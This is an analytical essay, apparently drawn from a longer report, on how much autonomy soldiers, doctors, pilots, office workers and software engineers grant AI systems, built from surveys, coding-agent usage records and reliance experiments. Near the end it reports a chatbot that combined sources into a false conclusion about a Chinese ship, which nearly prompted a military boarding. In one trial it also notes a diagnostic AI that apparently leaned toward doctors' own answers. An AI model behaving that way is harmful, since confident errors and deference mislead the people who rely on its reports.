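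Most of those tools have little autonomy. The most common use was summarising medical research and standards of care (39%), followed by drafting discharge instructions, care plans and progress notes (30%), then billing codes and visit notes (28%). Only 17% used AI to assist with diagnosis. A doctor can read a draft before signing it, so a high rate of use is weak evidence that the same doctor would let AI discharge the patient. The limit on autonomy may come under pressure at that review step, since a doctor who signs many good drafts a day will probably read later ones less carefully.

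Some answers suggest that doctors might go further. When asked how AI could affect their wellbeing and burnout, 70% of doctors chose the option that it would take over or replace some clinical tasks, and 73% chose less administrative work. But "some clinical tasks" could mean anything from taking a history to prescribing, and the question did not cover whether a doctor would check the result. About 40% of physicians who considered the tool relevant to their practice already used AI that gives patients health recommendations and helps them look after themselves, or expected to use it by the end of 2026. It's also unclear how much of that advice a doctor would see first.

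The association also found that 88% of doctors were at least mildly concerned about losing skills. Only 28% were very or somewhat concerned about their own skills, but 70% were about those of medical students and residents. This matters for AI autonomy even when a doctor keeps the final decision, because trainees who never learn to diagnose without AI may eventually approve its diagnoses without being able to tell when they are wrong. Human review would then offer less protection, so a doctor who wants the last word has a reason to limit AI in training as well as in treatment.

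The association asked physicians how much they wanted patients to use AI for nine tasks, which was the closest it came to asking about AI without a doctor. Physicians were most comfortable with patients asking AI about medicines and side effects, which 68% would sometimes or definitely want. They were least comfortable with patients using it to interpret test results, which 49% would never or rarely want for pathology and 46% for radiology.

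The association used stronger wording when it summarised these answers. Nearly half of respondents would "never" or "rarely" want patients to use AI to interpret radiology or pathology results, with 26% answering "never" for pathology and 25% for radiology. About 30% would sometimes or definitely want patients to use AI for each task. But the executive summary states that nearly half would "never" want this, and the press release states that nearly half "strongly oppose" it. A doctor who answers "rarely" presumably thinks it is sometimes a good idea, perhaps for a patient who has to wait a week for an appointment.

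Even the accurate figures do not measure how much autonomy doctors would allow a medical AI. A patient who types a scan report into a general chatbot is using a tool that no hospital has selected for the purpose, and the doctor may never hear about it. An approved system that reads scans and sends only the doubtful ones to a radiologist would be more autonomous in one sense but far better supervised, so someone could oppose the chatbot and favour the system. The association also surveyed only physicians, not nurses, who would often be the first to deal with the consequences of such a system's mistakes.

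### Pilots and the second seat

For pilots the public argument has been about crew size. Unions such as the Air Line Pilots Association in the United States and the European Cockpit Association oppose plans to fly airliners with only one pilot at the controls, whether for the cruise or for the whole flight. A union's position is different from a survey. It doesn't reveal how many pilots agree, how strongly, or whether those who fly long-haul at night take the same view as those who fly short daytime routes. (The European study of single-pilot flight was about safety, not about what pilots want.)

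Crew size is also a poor measure of autonomy. An airline could remove one pilot and give the other the final say on every decision, which would leave nobody to take over if that pilot fell ill. Or it could keep both pilots and give the automation more authority, such as the power to override them when they are about to fly into a mountain. A pilot might reasonably welcome the second change and reject the first. To find out how much autonomy pilots would accept, a researcher would have to ask separately about each phase of flight, who can override whom, and how many people are on the flight deck.

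### Do the answers fit together?

The table shows the main results. For airline pilots, it gives the unions' position, which cannot be compared directly with the survey results.

| Sector and sample | Date | Level of autonomy in question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military: more than 800 Australian trainee officers (Galliott and Wyatt) | Early 2019 | Four robots, from full human control to independent use of force | About 94% willing or somewhat willing to deploy with the least autonomous; about 47% unwilling or somewhat unwilling with the most autonomous |
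| Military: nearly 100 senior US officers (Lushenko) | October 2023 | Manual operation, shared control or full autonomy | Average trust of 0.68 under shared control and 0.59 under full autonomy, on a scale from 0 to 1 |
| Military: 88 soldiers, mostly American (Mezzacappa and colleagues) | December 2023 to September 2024 | Fully autonomous lethal weapons | Answers from "never" to full acceptance |
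| Military: 134 Finnish officers (Turunen and Keinonen) | 2023 and 2025 | AI that manages limited operations and gives orders; AI for routine tasks only | Support for demanding uses with a human involved; by 2025, most replies against a limit to routine tasks |
| Medicine: 1,692 US physicians (American Medical Association) | January to February 2026 | None specified for doctors' own tools; patients' use of AI | 72% use at least one tool; 49% never or rarely want patients to interpret pathology results with AI |
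| Aviation: airline pilots' unions | Current position, not a survey | One pilot at the controls for part or all of a flight | Opposed |

The rows measure four different things (willingness to deploy, trust, agreement and current use), so the last column can't show that practitioners everywhere welcome assistance but refuse to give up the final decision. A soldier might refuse to serve next to a robot but be glad for the army to send it somewhere else. Lushenko defines trust as a decision to use a technology because one expects it to perform reliably, and distinguishes this from believing that its use is legitimate. An officer could therefore give a weapon the highest trust rating and still think it wrong to let a machine kill.

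Small changes in a question's wording can affect answers as much as its topic does. Galliott and Wyatt cite an earlier experiment by the political scientist Michael Horowitz in which Americans' opposition to autonomous weapons fell from 48% to 27% when the weapons were described as protecting US soldiers and working better than remote-controlled ones. That 21-point drop is about as large as many of the differences that people might attribute to profession or country. Mezzacappa and colleagues admit that their questions should have been simpler and distinguished more clearly between semi-autonomous and fully autonomous weapons. Some of the disagreement among the soldiers they surveyed may have arisen because the soldiers pictured different weapons.

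What people say about AI can also differ from how they use it. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports a May 2025 experiment in which 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point tried to identify a target, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The experiment measures how much the cadets relied on advice. A cadet could follow the algorithm every time and still insist that only a person may order an attack, so it would make little sense to add the cadets' behaviour to the table as a fifth military opinion on autonomy.

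None of the samples represents a whole profession. The Australians were trainees, so calling them practitioners is a stretch. In an article for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, Lushenko acknowledges that the war-college officers were a convenience sample and do not represent the US military. The officers gave more than 800 ratings between them, which makes the comparisons between features more precise, but collecting nine ratings from one officer does not make the sample more representative.

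Attitudes also vary with age and rank. In November 2023 Lushenko repeated the experiment with nearly 500 American students training to become officers. They trusted AI more than the senior officers did and were more willing to work with less accurate systems, particularly when these contributed most to the mission. Anyone who wants to be guided by soldiers would have to choose between those who have commanded in war and those who will spend their careers working with these systems. The older officers' caution about accuracy seems to deserve more weight because they know more about the consequences of misidentifying a target, but this does not make them better judges of what the technology can do.

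In the earlier article, Lushenko presents the war-college survey as a study of trust in AI on the battlefield, but in the 2026 paper as a study of AI in strategic decisions, such as whether to go to war. The survey's scenario described an army using a new technology in a war that had already begun. Lushenko argues that attitudes probably carry over from one level to the other, and suggests that anyone who doubts this could repeat the experiment with explicitly strategic scenarios. Until somebody does, the results are better evidence of attitudes toward weapons and battlefield tools than toward AI advice to a president.

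The differences between the surveys' dates are the hardest to allow for. The Australian trainees answered more than three years before ChatGPT appeared, so their replies are now mainly of historical interest. The war-college officers answered before American forces made heavy use of AI targeting software in the war against Iran. Doctors' use of AI nearly doubled between the 2023 and 2026 surveys, and the Finnish officers surveyed in 2025 were more favourable than those surveyed in 2023. But each Finnish course had different students, and the medical association changed its list of tools and began to include people who had not finished the questionnaire. Opinion has probably moved towards AI in both professions, but we can't tell from these figures by how much.

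The most reliable comparisons come from surveys that asked the same people the same question about different systems. Two surveys, both about war, did this for autonomy, and respondents in both accepted full autonomy least. In Lushenko's experiment, full autonomy scored only modestly below shared control and still above the midpoint, and the officers also trusted manual operation less than shared control. In the Australian survey, willingness fell steeply as the robots became more independent, but the use of force changed along with the autonomy. The medical survey never described the same tool with and without a doctor's approval, so the claim that doctors are reluctant to give up the final decision rests mostly on what their organisations say and on disputes such as the one in Utah.

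### Wanting a say and wanting the last word

Few of these surveys asked who should decide how far AI may act alone. An officer who distrusts autonomous strikes might want soldiers to set the limit, or might prefer a law that no commander can set aside under pressure. Lushenko found that officers who favoured congressional approval for military AI tended to trust it more, although the statistical evidence for this was weak. The Finnish officers who wanted to set limits case by case were arguing against a particular kind of rule, and their view is compatible with a general, a minister or a court deciding each case.

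The American Medical Association asked physicians what part they wanted in decisions about adopting AI in their own practices. According to its press release, 85% want to be "consulted or directly involved". The full report shows that 55% preferred to be consulted and 30% wanted responsibility. So the majority asked only for the weakest version of the practitioners' claim, a right to be heard, and fewer than a third asked for something close to a right to decide. The question was also limited to their own practices, and a surgeon who wants to choose the software in the operating theatre may not want to write the rules for every hospital in the country.

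The soldiers in the US Army survey also generally seemed glad to give advice on the design of these weapons, though soldiers who chose to fill in a questionnaire were perhaps more likely to feel that way. Their advice was for engineers, who would not have to follow it.

Doctors seem to give formal validation of an AI tool more weight than their colleagues' opinions. When physicians rated what would make them more likely to adopt a tool, 88% considered it important that a trusted body had validated its safety and effectiveness and would keep monitoring it. Only 48% said the same about a recommendation from leaders in their practice or specialty, and 44% said so about knowing other physicians who used the tool. When they ranked possible regulations, they put clear rules on who is liable for errors first, and neither doctors nor developers can write those rules alone.

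## What do workers want when all are asked the same question, and what do engineers do when they can choose?

Surveys of soldiers, doctors and pilots are hard to compare because their questions differed. Between January and May 2025, Shao, Zope and colleagues at Stanford University asked 1,500 American workers in 104 occupations the same questions about tasks from their own jobs. Their paper, *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025), covers 844 tasks, which 52 AI experts also rated. The tasks came from a US Department of Labor database and can all be done on a computer, so the study does not cover flying an aircraft or operating on a patient.

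### One survey for 104 occupations

Each worker first talked aloud about their job and AI, confirmed that they knew the task, and thought about whether they enjoyed it and whether they feared for their job. They then rated how much they would want AI to do the task if AI could do all of it, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("entirely"). For 46.1% of tasks, the average rating was above 3, which Shao and colleagues count as a positive attitude to automation.

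Few workers felt strongly, with average ratings between 2 and 4 for about 87% of tasks. The cut-off of 3 is also rather arbitrary, because 3 means "moderately" and the strongest opposition a worker could express was "not at all". A task averaging 2.9 counts as one that workers did not favour automating, although the typical worker wanted it automated to a moderate extent. Among answers of 3 or more, the most common reason for wanting automation was to free up time for more valuable work (69%).

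In arts, design and media, only 17.1% of tasks averaged above 3, but workers in this sector were still open to some uses of AI. One wanted it to make the workflow less tedious but added "No content creation", and another would use it to manage projects but never to replace artists. Both distinguished the work they considered their own from the administration around it, a distinction that an average for the whole occupation would hide.

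For the other main question, workers used the Human Agency Scale, which Shao and colleagues devised for the study, to rate how much collaboration with the AI "would be needed to complete this task effectively".

| Level | Description | Collaboration needed, in the workers' questionnaire |
|---|---|---|
| H1 | "AI agent handles the task entirely on its own" | None |
| H2 | "AI agent needs minimal human input for optimal performance" | Limited |
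| H3 | "AI agent and human form equal partnership, outperforming either alone" | Moderate |
| H4 | "AI agent requires human input to successfully complete the task" | Considerable |
| H5 | "AI agent cannot function without continuous human involvement" | Essential |

Equal partnership (H3) was the most common choice in 47 of the 104 occupations. Editing was the only occupation in which most tasks were rated H5.

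These levels do not translate directly into autonomy limits. An AI that prepares a whole tax return and then waits for an accountant to sign it needs very little human input, which puts it at about H2, but a human still has to approve its work. Two equal partners still need a rule for settling disagreements. The workers who chose H3 wanted to take part in the work, but may or may not have wanted the final say.

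### Why workers and experts gave different answers

The experts were researchers and engineers who work on AI agents, which are systems that can plan and carry out a task in several steps. They used the same five levels to rate how much human involvement each task required, given what AI could do at the time. Workers and experts chose the same level for 26.9% of tasks. For 47.5%, workers wanted more human involvement than the experts thought necessary, and for the remaining quarter or so, they wanted less. The disagreement was widest where experts saw the least need for people. The experts rated 16 occupations mainly at H1, including computer programmers, proofreaders and travel agents.

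The experts rated what was feasible, while Shao and colleagues treat the workers' answers as what they desired, so the gap alone doesn't show that the workers underestimate AI or that the experts underestimate the work. Both ratings would be right if, for example, a proofreader accepted that AI could correct a manuscript alone but still wanted to go through it, because they enjoy the work or will have to answer for any mistakes.

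However, the workers' question asked what "would be needed", not what they would like. A worker who took it literally was making a prediction about AI, and if an expert predicted otherwise, one of them was wrong. The follow-up question mixed wishes with predictions. Workers could explain their answer by ticking that the task involved important decisions they would like to control, which is a wish, or that somebody needed to check the quality of the result, which is partly a claim about how well AI performs. None of the levels is accurate for a worker who believes AI could do a task but wants to keep doing it, since even H5 describes an AI that cannot manage without a person. So the 47.5% includes both differences in values and disagreements about facts, in unknown proportions.

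The survey also collected few ratings per task, at most about eight on average from a total of 7,016, and workers with the same job often disagreed. After accounting for workers' backgrounds and attitudes, the task itself explained only about 5% of the remaining variation in how much automation they wanted. A statement such as "editors want to stay closely involved" therefore describes the most common view in a small and divided group. Workers with more than ten years in their occupation wanted slightly more automation than those with one or two years, other things being equal.

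Shao and colleagues acknowledge that workers may not know what AI can do, that some may hide their views because they fear for their jobs, and that the study covers only 104 of the 287 occupations that mainly use computers. The expert ratings are now the weakest part of the study, because they describe the AI of early 2025. Within about a year, the evaluation group METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 could succeed half the time at software tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. Experts would now presumably put many tasks lower on the scale, which would widen the gap between their ratings and workers' wishes if those wishes had stayed the same.

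But workers' wishes may well have changed too. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 289 American adults about 45 uses of AI agents, from booking travel to emotional support. People who had already used AI for a task tended to want more of it automated. Using AI could make people more willing to delegate, or people who are already willing could be the first to try it. When describing their preferences in their own words, many participants favoured what Wheeler and colleagues call bounded autonomy, in which AI does much of the work while a person stays involved, supervises or makes the final decision. That preference would be hard to record as a single level on the Human Agency Scale.

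### From what people say to what they do

Surveys collect stated preferences. Economists contrast these with revealed preferences, which they infer from choices that have consequences. Shao and colleagues compared the two using records of how people used Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, around the beginning of 2025. The ten occupations whose workers most wanted automation accounted for only 1.26% of the use.

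Those workers may still have been sincere. Some of the occupations may be small, some employers may forbid chatbots, and suitable tools may not have been built. The last explanation has some support. Shao and colleagues matched AI companies backed by Y Combinator, an investor in start-ups, to the tasks their products could help with, and 41% of the matches were to tasks that workers had little wish to automate. Such tasks made up 44% of all the tasks, so the companies' choices were roughly what one would expect if they had ignored what workers wanted.

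*Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) later applied the Human Agency Scale to behaviour, using an AI model to classify 249,834 conversations with Claude from April and May 2026. The person led and the AI assisted in 72% of them, while the AI worked largely alone in 18.2%. The AI worked largely alone most often when making presentations (58.7%) and converting documents between formats (53.3%), where mistakes are easy to find and fix. People were also less likely to use the AI's output unchanged when more was at stake, doing so in 21% of conversations about trivial matters and 13% of those with the highest stakes.

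The 72% probably understates how much people are willing to delegate. A chatbot does nothing until somebody writes to it, which favours human leadership. The sample also excluded Claude Code and Claude Cowork, which Anthropic designed for handing over whole tasks, so people who wanted to delegate may have been using those instead.

### Engineers and their coding agents

Software engineers come closer than most practitioners to deciding for themselves how much autonomy their AI tools have. A coding agent such as Claude Code can edit files, run commands and test the results. Until August 2026, it asked for approval before each action by default, but users could turn these requests off.

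Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people who had used the agent fewer than 50 times let it act without any approval in about 20% of sessions, and that by 750 sessions the figure was over 40%. Interruptions also increased, from 5% of turns among people with around 10 sessions to about 9% among more experienced users. A turn is the work the agent does after each message from the user. Experienced users had moved from approving actions beforehand towards monitoring the agent and interrupting it, but even the most experienced kept some form of approval in more than half of their sessions.

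Anthropic takes the interruptions as a sign of active monitoring. That is plausible, but a person who approves every step has little need to interrupt, so interruptions would probably rise after a switch to automatic approval even if people paid no more attention. Some interruptions also had purposes other than catching errors. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical information or a correction, but 17% came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% came when the user had enough help to continue alone.

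The most experienced users were also unusual. The figures cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them the following February, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. Engineers who disliked the agent had presumably stopped using it long before then, so the trend may reflect who stayed as much as how individual users changed. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the subject, because it sells the agent and argues against rules that would make people approve every action.

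Knowledge of the task seems to matter as well as practice with the tool. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used an AI model to classify about 400,000 sessions by how well the user appeared to understand the task. An accountant who had never written a program could count as an expert if they knew exactly which accounting rules the program had to enforce. Each instruction from an expert set off about 12 actions by the agent, compared with 5 for a novice. This goes against the idea that the people who know the work best will be the most reluctant to let AI do it. But the method partly builds in this link, because the model judged expertise partly by how precise the instructions were, and an agent can do more with a precise instruction before it has to stop.

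Users made about 70% of the decisions on what to do but only 20% of those on how to do it. Similarly, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of requests to take a single action but rejected 39% of the plans that the agent proposed. An engineer who says in a survey that people should approve what AI does might be thinking of plans, and might happily stop approving individual commands.

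The 97% is hard to interpret. Most of the requests may have been harmless, or people may have stopped reading them. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners handle such requests, draws on earlier security research to argue that showing people a prompt does not ensure that they understand it. Fatigue is another possible explanation. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) found that most developers considered supervising agents demanding, even when their overall workload had fallen. An engineer who turns off approvals at the end of a long day wants fewer interruptions, but does not necessarily believe that the agent should act alone.

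Engineers also start from a default that someone else has set. On 14 August 2026 Anthropic began making "auto mode" the default for new sessions on most of its paid plans for individuals and teams. In this mode, an automated check reviews each action and blocks those it classes as risky, so users no longer have to approve every action themselves. Users can switch back, and a company's administrators can lock the setting for everyone. Before the change, engineers who worked without approvals had usually chosen to. Now many will do so because they never changed the settings, so the records will be weaker evidence of what engineers want.

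### Trust that depends on checking

Engineers' stated views fit their behaviour fairly well. In the *Developer Survey 2026* from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, 14,304 people chose the statement that best described their trust in AI's output at work. Nearly half (48.0%) trusted it when they could easily verify it. Another 16.3% trusted it for many tasks but not for important decisions, and 16.3% trusted it only for low-risk tasks. Just 6.6% trusted it for many tasks including important decisions, while 12.3% did not trust it for most tasks.

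Their use of AI followed the same pattern. In Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 67% of those who developed with AI used it to write code in areas they knew, but only 20% used it to deploy, run or repair the live systems that customers depend on. Engineers can test new code before anyone else sees it, but customers may be the first to notice when a live system fails.

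Stack Overflow reports that more than 87% of respondents had some trust in AI's output, up from 31% a year earlier, but the two surveys offered different answer choices. The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever but trust is slipping* reported that 46% did not trust the accuracy of AI tools in 2025. Someone who checks everything could have been in that group and then, without changing their mind, joined the largest trusting group in 2026 by choosing "I trust it when I can easily verify the output". Our World in Data also points out that the respondents are not a random sample of programmers, since regular visitors to the site are more likely to see the survey.

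Developers' trust in AI seems to fall with programming experience and rise with use of AI. Stack Overflow's *Domain expertise still wanted* (2026) describes veteran developers as the most distrustful, and reports that 49% of daily users of AI trusted it in 2025, compared with 30% of weekly users. An employer that asked its most senior engineers how much autonomy to grant AI agents could therefore get different advice depending on whether those engineers had used them.

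Behaviour is most useful as evidence when people do not yet know how much control they want. *Hedwig* (2026), which proposes a way for coding agents to adjust their autonomy to the developer, found that developers do not want one level of control for everything and often discover how much they want only after working with an agent for some time. People surveyed about a system they have never used have to guess what they would want, and this was true of many of the soldiers who answered questions about autonomous weapons. Records of use also show distinctions that people might not think to mention, such as the one between plans and single commands.

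Usage records leave out people who refused the tool, and they rarely include the reasons for users' choices. They also do not show that users chose well, since engineers can misjudge even how much time AI saves them.

### Why other fields may not follow software

Engineers can experiment with autonomy because they can reverse most mistakes. An engineer can usually run the code, compare it with the previous version and restore the old one if necessary. In a sample of nearly a million actions by AI agents, about half of them in software engineering, Anthropic's model classed only 0.8%, or about 8,000, as irreversible. Anthropic warns that trust may develop more slowly in law, medicine and finance, where checking the AI's work can take as much expertise as doing it.

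The engineer also bears much of the harm when an agent makes a mistake. If an agent ruins an afternoon's work, the engineer who let it run unsupervised loses the afternoon and has a good reason to be more careful next time. A doctor who lets AI renew prescriptions without review saves time, while the patient bears most of the medical risk. The doctor may also never hear about a mistake, and so may not learn from it. How much autonomy engineers grant is therefore poor evidence of how much doctors would grant, and poorer evidence of how much patients would accept.

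Interviews in other professions suggest that the same considerations lead people to different choices. For *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025) interviewed 16 people in medicine, law, journalism and the public sector. Four things influenced whether people chose to use an AI tool: their professional background, their view of the tool, the consequences for themselves, and the effects on others such as clients, patients and employers.

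One of their comparisons concerns tools that search and analyse large collections of documents. All four interviewees from journalism found these extremely helpful, and lawyers and public-sector workers used them too. Doctors could have used similar tools to search patients' histories but seldom did. Journalists often write about subjects outside their expertise and may get only a mild reprimand for an error at the research stage. Doctors have more confidence in their own judgment, already have well-tested alternatives such as established risk scores, and worry about malpractice claims. One medical interviewee did not want instructions from an algorithm "unless they're going to take the liability away".

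Interviewees, like engineers, cared how easily they could check AI's work. One in the public sector was comfortable asking AI for spreadsheet formulas because a wrong formula doesn't work. A legal interviewee objected to software that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend, because a defence lawyer can cross-examine an expert witness but not a score. The defendant has the most to lose from an error there, but has no part in choosing the tool.

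The study is small. Only two of its 16 interviewees were from law, and five were mainly researchers. It also covers whether people consult AI, mostly for information or drafts, rather than whether they would let it act. But it suggests that doctors' caution comes partly from liability rules, which could change without any improvement in AI. A doctor who refuses a tool today over the risk of a lawsuit might accept the same tool if its developer had to pay for its errors.

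Many workers have no such choice. Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026), in *From Tool to Agent*, interviewed 16 people who worked with AI in healthcare, finance and management. The doctors kept the final decision, but the bankers had to explain to customers loan decisions that automated systems had made. Lee and colleagues call this an accountability-authority asymmetry, meaning that the worker still answers for the outcome when the AI has the power to decide. Because these bankers did not control the decisions, counting how often they went along with the system would not show how much autonomy they thought it should have.

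## How well do practitioners judge what AI can do?

Practitioners who want to set an autonomy limit are claiming, in part, that they can tell when AI does the work well enough to operate without supervision. That judgment requires knowledge of the system as well as the task. Researchers have tested the claim by giving programmers and doctors real or realistic work, with and without AI, and comparing their beliefs or choices with a measured result.

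### Two kinds of error

A practitioner can misjudge AI by relying on it when it is wrong, or by overruling it when it is right. Researchers call these errors over-reliance and under-reliance. Over-reliance is the more familiar worry, but either error can harm a patient.

Suppose an AI gets 95 out of 100 cases right. A doctor reviews them all and corrects three of the five errors, but also changes four right answers to wrong ones. The review increases the number of errors from five to six.

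More generally, suppose the AI is wrong in a share *e* of cases, and the reviewer corrects a share *c* of its errors but spoils a share *s* of its right answers. Review reduces the number of errors only if

*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *s*

The doctor in the example corrects 60% of the AI's errors, so review helps only if the doctor wrongly changes fewer than about 3.2% of the AI's right answers. If a better AI were wrong in just 1% of cases, the limit for the same doctor would fall to about 0.6%. As the AI improves, a reviewer whose skill hasn't declined can therefore start to do more harm than good.

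The formula treats all errors as equally bad, which they rarely are. A doctor who catches one fatal dose may be worth having even if they add several harmless mistakes. Still, anyone who sets an autonomy limit has to estimate both shares, and practitioners probably learn much more about the errors they catch than about the ones they add. A doctor will remember catching a wrong dose but may never find out that they overruled a correct diagnosis, because the patient may recover anyway or go elsewhere.

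### Programmers who thought AI made them faster

It should be easier to judge whether a tool saves time than whether it makes rare mistakes. In the first half of 2025, METR tested how well programmers judge time savings (Becker, Rush and colleagues, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, 2025). It recruited 16 programmers to complete 246 tasks in large software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The programmers chose the tasks, and a simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI for each one.

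The programmers predicted beforehand that AI would cut the time a task took by 24%, and afterwards they estimated that it had cut the time by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a margin of error from 2% to 39%. That measurement came mainly from the times the programmers themselves had recorded for each task, so their overall impression contradicted their own records.

Outside experts did worse than the practitioners. Becker and colleagues described the study to economists, who predicted time savings of 39%, and to machine-learning researchers, who predicted 38%. The practitioners were the best judges of the three groups, but they still got the direction of the effect wrong, and months of direct experience barely changed their minds.

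The trial was small, and its setting was hard for AI. The programmers knew their projects extremely well, the projects had strict quality standards, and fewer than half had used the main AI tool before. The tools are also long out of date. In August 2025 METR began a second experiment with 57 programmers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported that the returning programmers took 18% less time with AI and the new ones 4% less, though both margins of error included no effect.

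METR calls this very weak evidence of how large the benefit is, and thinks the true saving is probably larger. The experiment missed many of the people and tasks that AI helps most. Some programmers refused to join because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and a cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably put off others. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI.

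Programmers who say in 2026 that AI saves them time are probably right. But this gives us little reason to trust their judgment, because they said the same in early 2025, when it was false. A programmer who believed all along that AI saved them 20% of their time could have gone from wrong to roughly right without getting any better at judging it.

### Doctors, AI and the two together

Medical trials can measure how well doctors do alone, how well the AI does alone and how well they do together. In *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), Everett, Bunning and colleagues gave 70 American physicians up to six written cases based on real patients. The AI, a customised version of GPT-4, made its own diagnosis, compared it with the doctor's and commented on the differences. Other physicians graded the answers without knowing who or what had written them. Some doctors saw the AI's opinion first and others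 gave their own first, but the order made no significant difference to the overall score.

An earlier trial with the same cases had a much less encouraging result. Doctors with access to ordinary GPT-4 scored 76%, barely above the 74% of those without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%, according to the review of AI and clinical reasoning in *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026). The better result in the later trial suggests that how doctors work with AI matters a great deal, though the participants and the software also differed.

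In a third experiment, 46 physicians in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026, *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*). They answered each question alone, then saw the answer and sources of an AI system called CORA and could change their own answer.

AI did much worse in an experiment on sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) gave 228 American critical care physicians difficult cases and asked them to choose a combination of fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure. Five sepsis experts had rated every possible choice in advance.

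| Trial | Work | Doctors alone | AI alone | Doctors with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 trial in Sánchez | Written diagnostic cases | 74% | 92% | 76% |
| Everett and colleagues | The same cases, with AI designed for collaboration | 75% | 87% or 90% (the paper gives both) | 82% to 85% |
| Chanda and colleagues | Multiple-choice questions in dermatology | 70.8% | About 87.5% (calculated from the paper's counts) | 82.6% |
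| Sivaraman and colleagues | Complex sepsis treatment | 47.1% | 31.8% | 56.3% with a single recommendation |

The scores measure different things, so only comparisons within a row mean much. Doctors scored higher with AI than without it in every row, although the improvement in the first and last rows could be due to chance. In the first three rows, the AI working alone scored highest, though in the trial by Everett and colleagues its lead over the doctors who used it could also be due to chance.

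*Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* summarises a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 experiments from many fields. People working with AI outperformed people alone in 85% of the studies, but on average they did slightly worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone, especially when the task was to make a decision.

In the dermatology experiment, doctors switched to the right answer 64.3% of the time when they were wrong and CORA was right, and they kept their answer 64.6% of the time when they were right and CORA was wrong. They were clearly doing more than obeying or ignoring CORA, and their error rates in the two situations look about equal.

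The error counts were much less balanced, because CORA was usually right. Across 736 decisions, the doctors kept a wrong answer 61 times despite correct advice and gave up a right answer 17 times after wrong advice. If they had always known whether to trust CORA or themselves, they would have been right in about 94% of decisions. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, about half the possible improvement.

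These results do not show that CORA should treat patients alone. Each question had one correct answer and supplied the relevant facts, whereas a dermatologist has to examine the patient and work out which facts matter before choosing a diagnosis. But the doctors used a version of CORA built on Llama 4, a fairly weak model by 2026 standards. A version built on GPT-5 was right on 93% of a larger set of similar questions. If doctors kept rejecting correct advice at the same rate, they would miss more correct answers with the stronger model.

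Agreement between a doctor and an AI can also mislead. Everett and colleagues instructed their AI to form its own view before considering the doctor's, but the transcripts suggested that it sometimes leaned towards what the doctor had already written. A doctor who takes such agreement for an independent second opinion may become more confident in a mistake.

### When wrong advice looks well supported

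Reviewers would catch more errors if wrong advice looked different from right advice. In the dermatology experiment, doctors rated whether CORA's sources supported its answer. When CORA was wrong, doctors who had started with the right answer kept it in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought the sources didn't support CORA, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought the sources did. The difference is very large, though the samples are small.

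The doctors were using a sensible rule, since CORA was right far more often when its sources supported it. The rule also helped them accept good advice. They corrected their own mistakes in 77% of cases with a supporting source and 34% without one. But the rule fails on errors that come with credible-looking evidence, which are the errors a reviewer most needs to catch.

Explaining an AI's reasoning to practitioners and teaching them about its limits may not be enough to protect them from its errors. *From model failure to system harm* describes a randomised study of 457 clinicians in which systematically biased AI cut diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Showing the clinicians images to explain the AI's reasoning did not significantly protect them. Sánchez cites a trial in which wrong advice still misled physicians who had been taught about AI and its limits, so practitioners can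 know that AI makes mistakes and still miss a particular one.

The way an AI presents its advice also affects how well doctors use it. The sepsis physicians chose the best treatment more often when the AI recommended one option (56.3%) than when it listed options to avoid (42.9%). Sivaraman and colleagues had expected less prescriptive advice to protect doctors from over-reliance, but some doctors found it confusing or wanted to know what to do instead. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* reports a radiology experiment in which the AI's standard answers improved doctors' accuracy by 5 points, which could be chance, but the format of the advice had a large effect. Even if a hospital changes only how the advice is displayed, it may need to test its doctors with the AI again.

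### The false report about a Chinese ship

A false intelligence report nearly led American forces to board a Chinese ship during the war with Iran. According to *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026), an analyst at Special Operations Command asked an AI chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report, which circulated within the military.

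The episode "almost started a war", according to one of CNN's sources. Aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials looked more closely at the underlying intelligence and discovered the error.

Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, calls this a textbook case of automation bias, in which people trust automated systems too much and overlook problems the systems have not flagged. Jacquelyn Schneider, a Stanford researcher and former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that bad analysts have always failed to ask where their data came from. Schneider thinks AI makes it much easier to be confident and harder to see the source.

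The story rests on anonymous sources, and nobody has published how many AI-assisted reports are accurate or how many false ones analysts stop. We therefore cannot estimate from it how often reviewers fail, but it suggests how they can fail. The AI made a mistake, then wrote it up in a format that officers were used to trusting. Anyone who read only the report would have had little reason to doubt it, and the people who finally caught the error did so by going back to the evidence.

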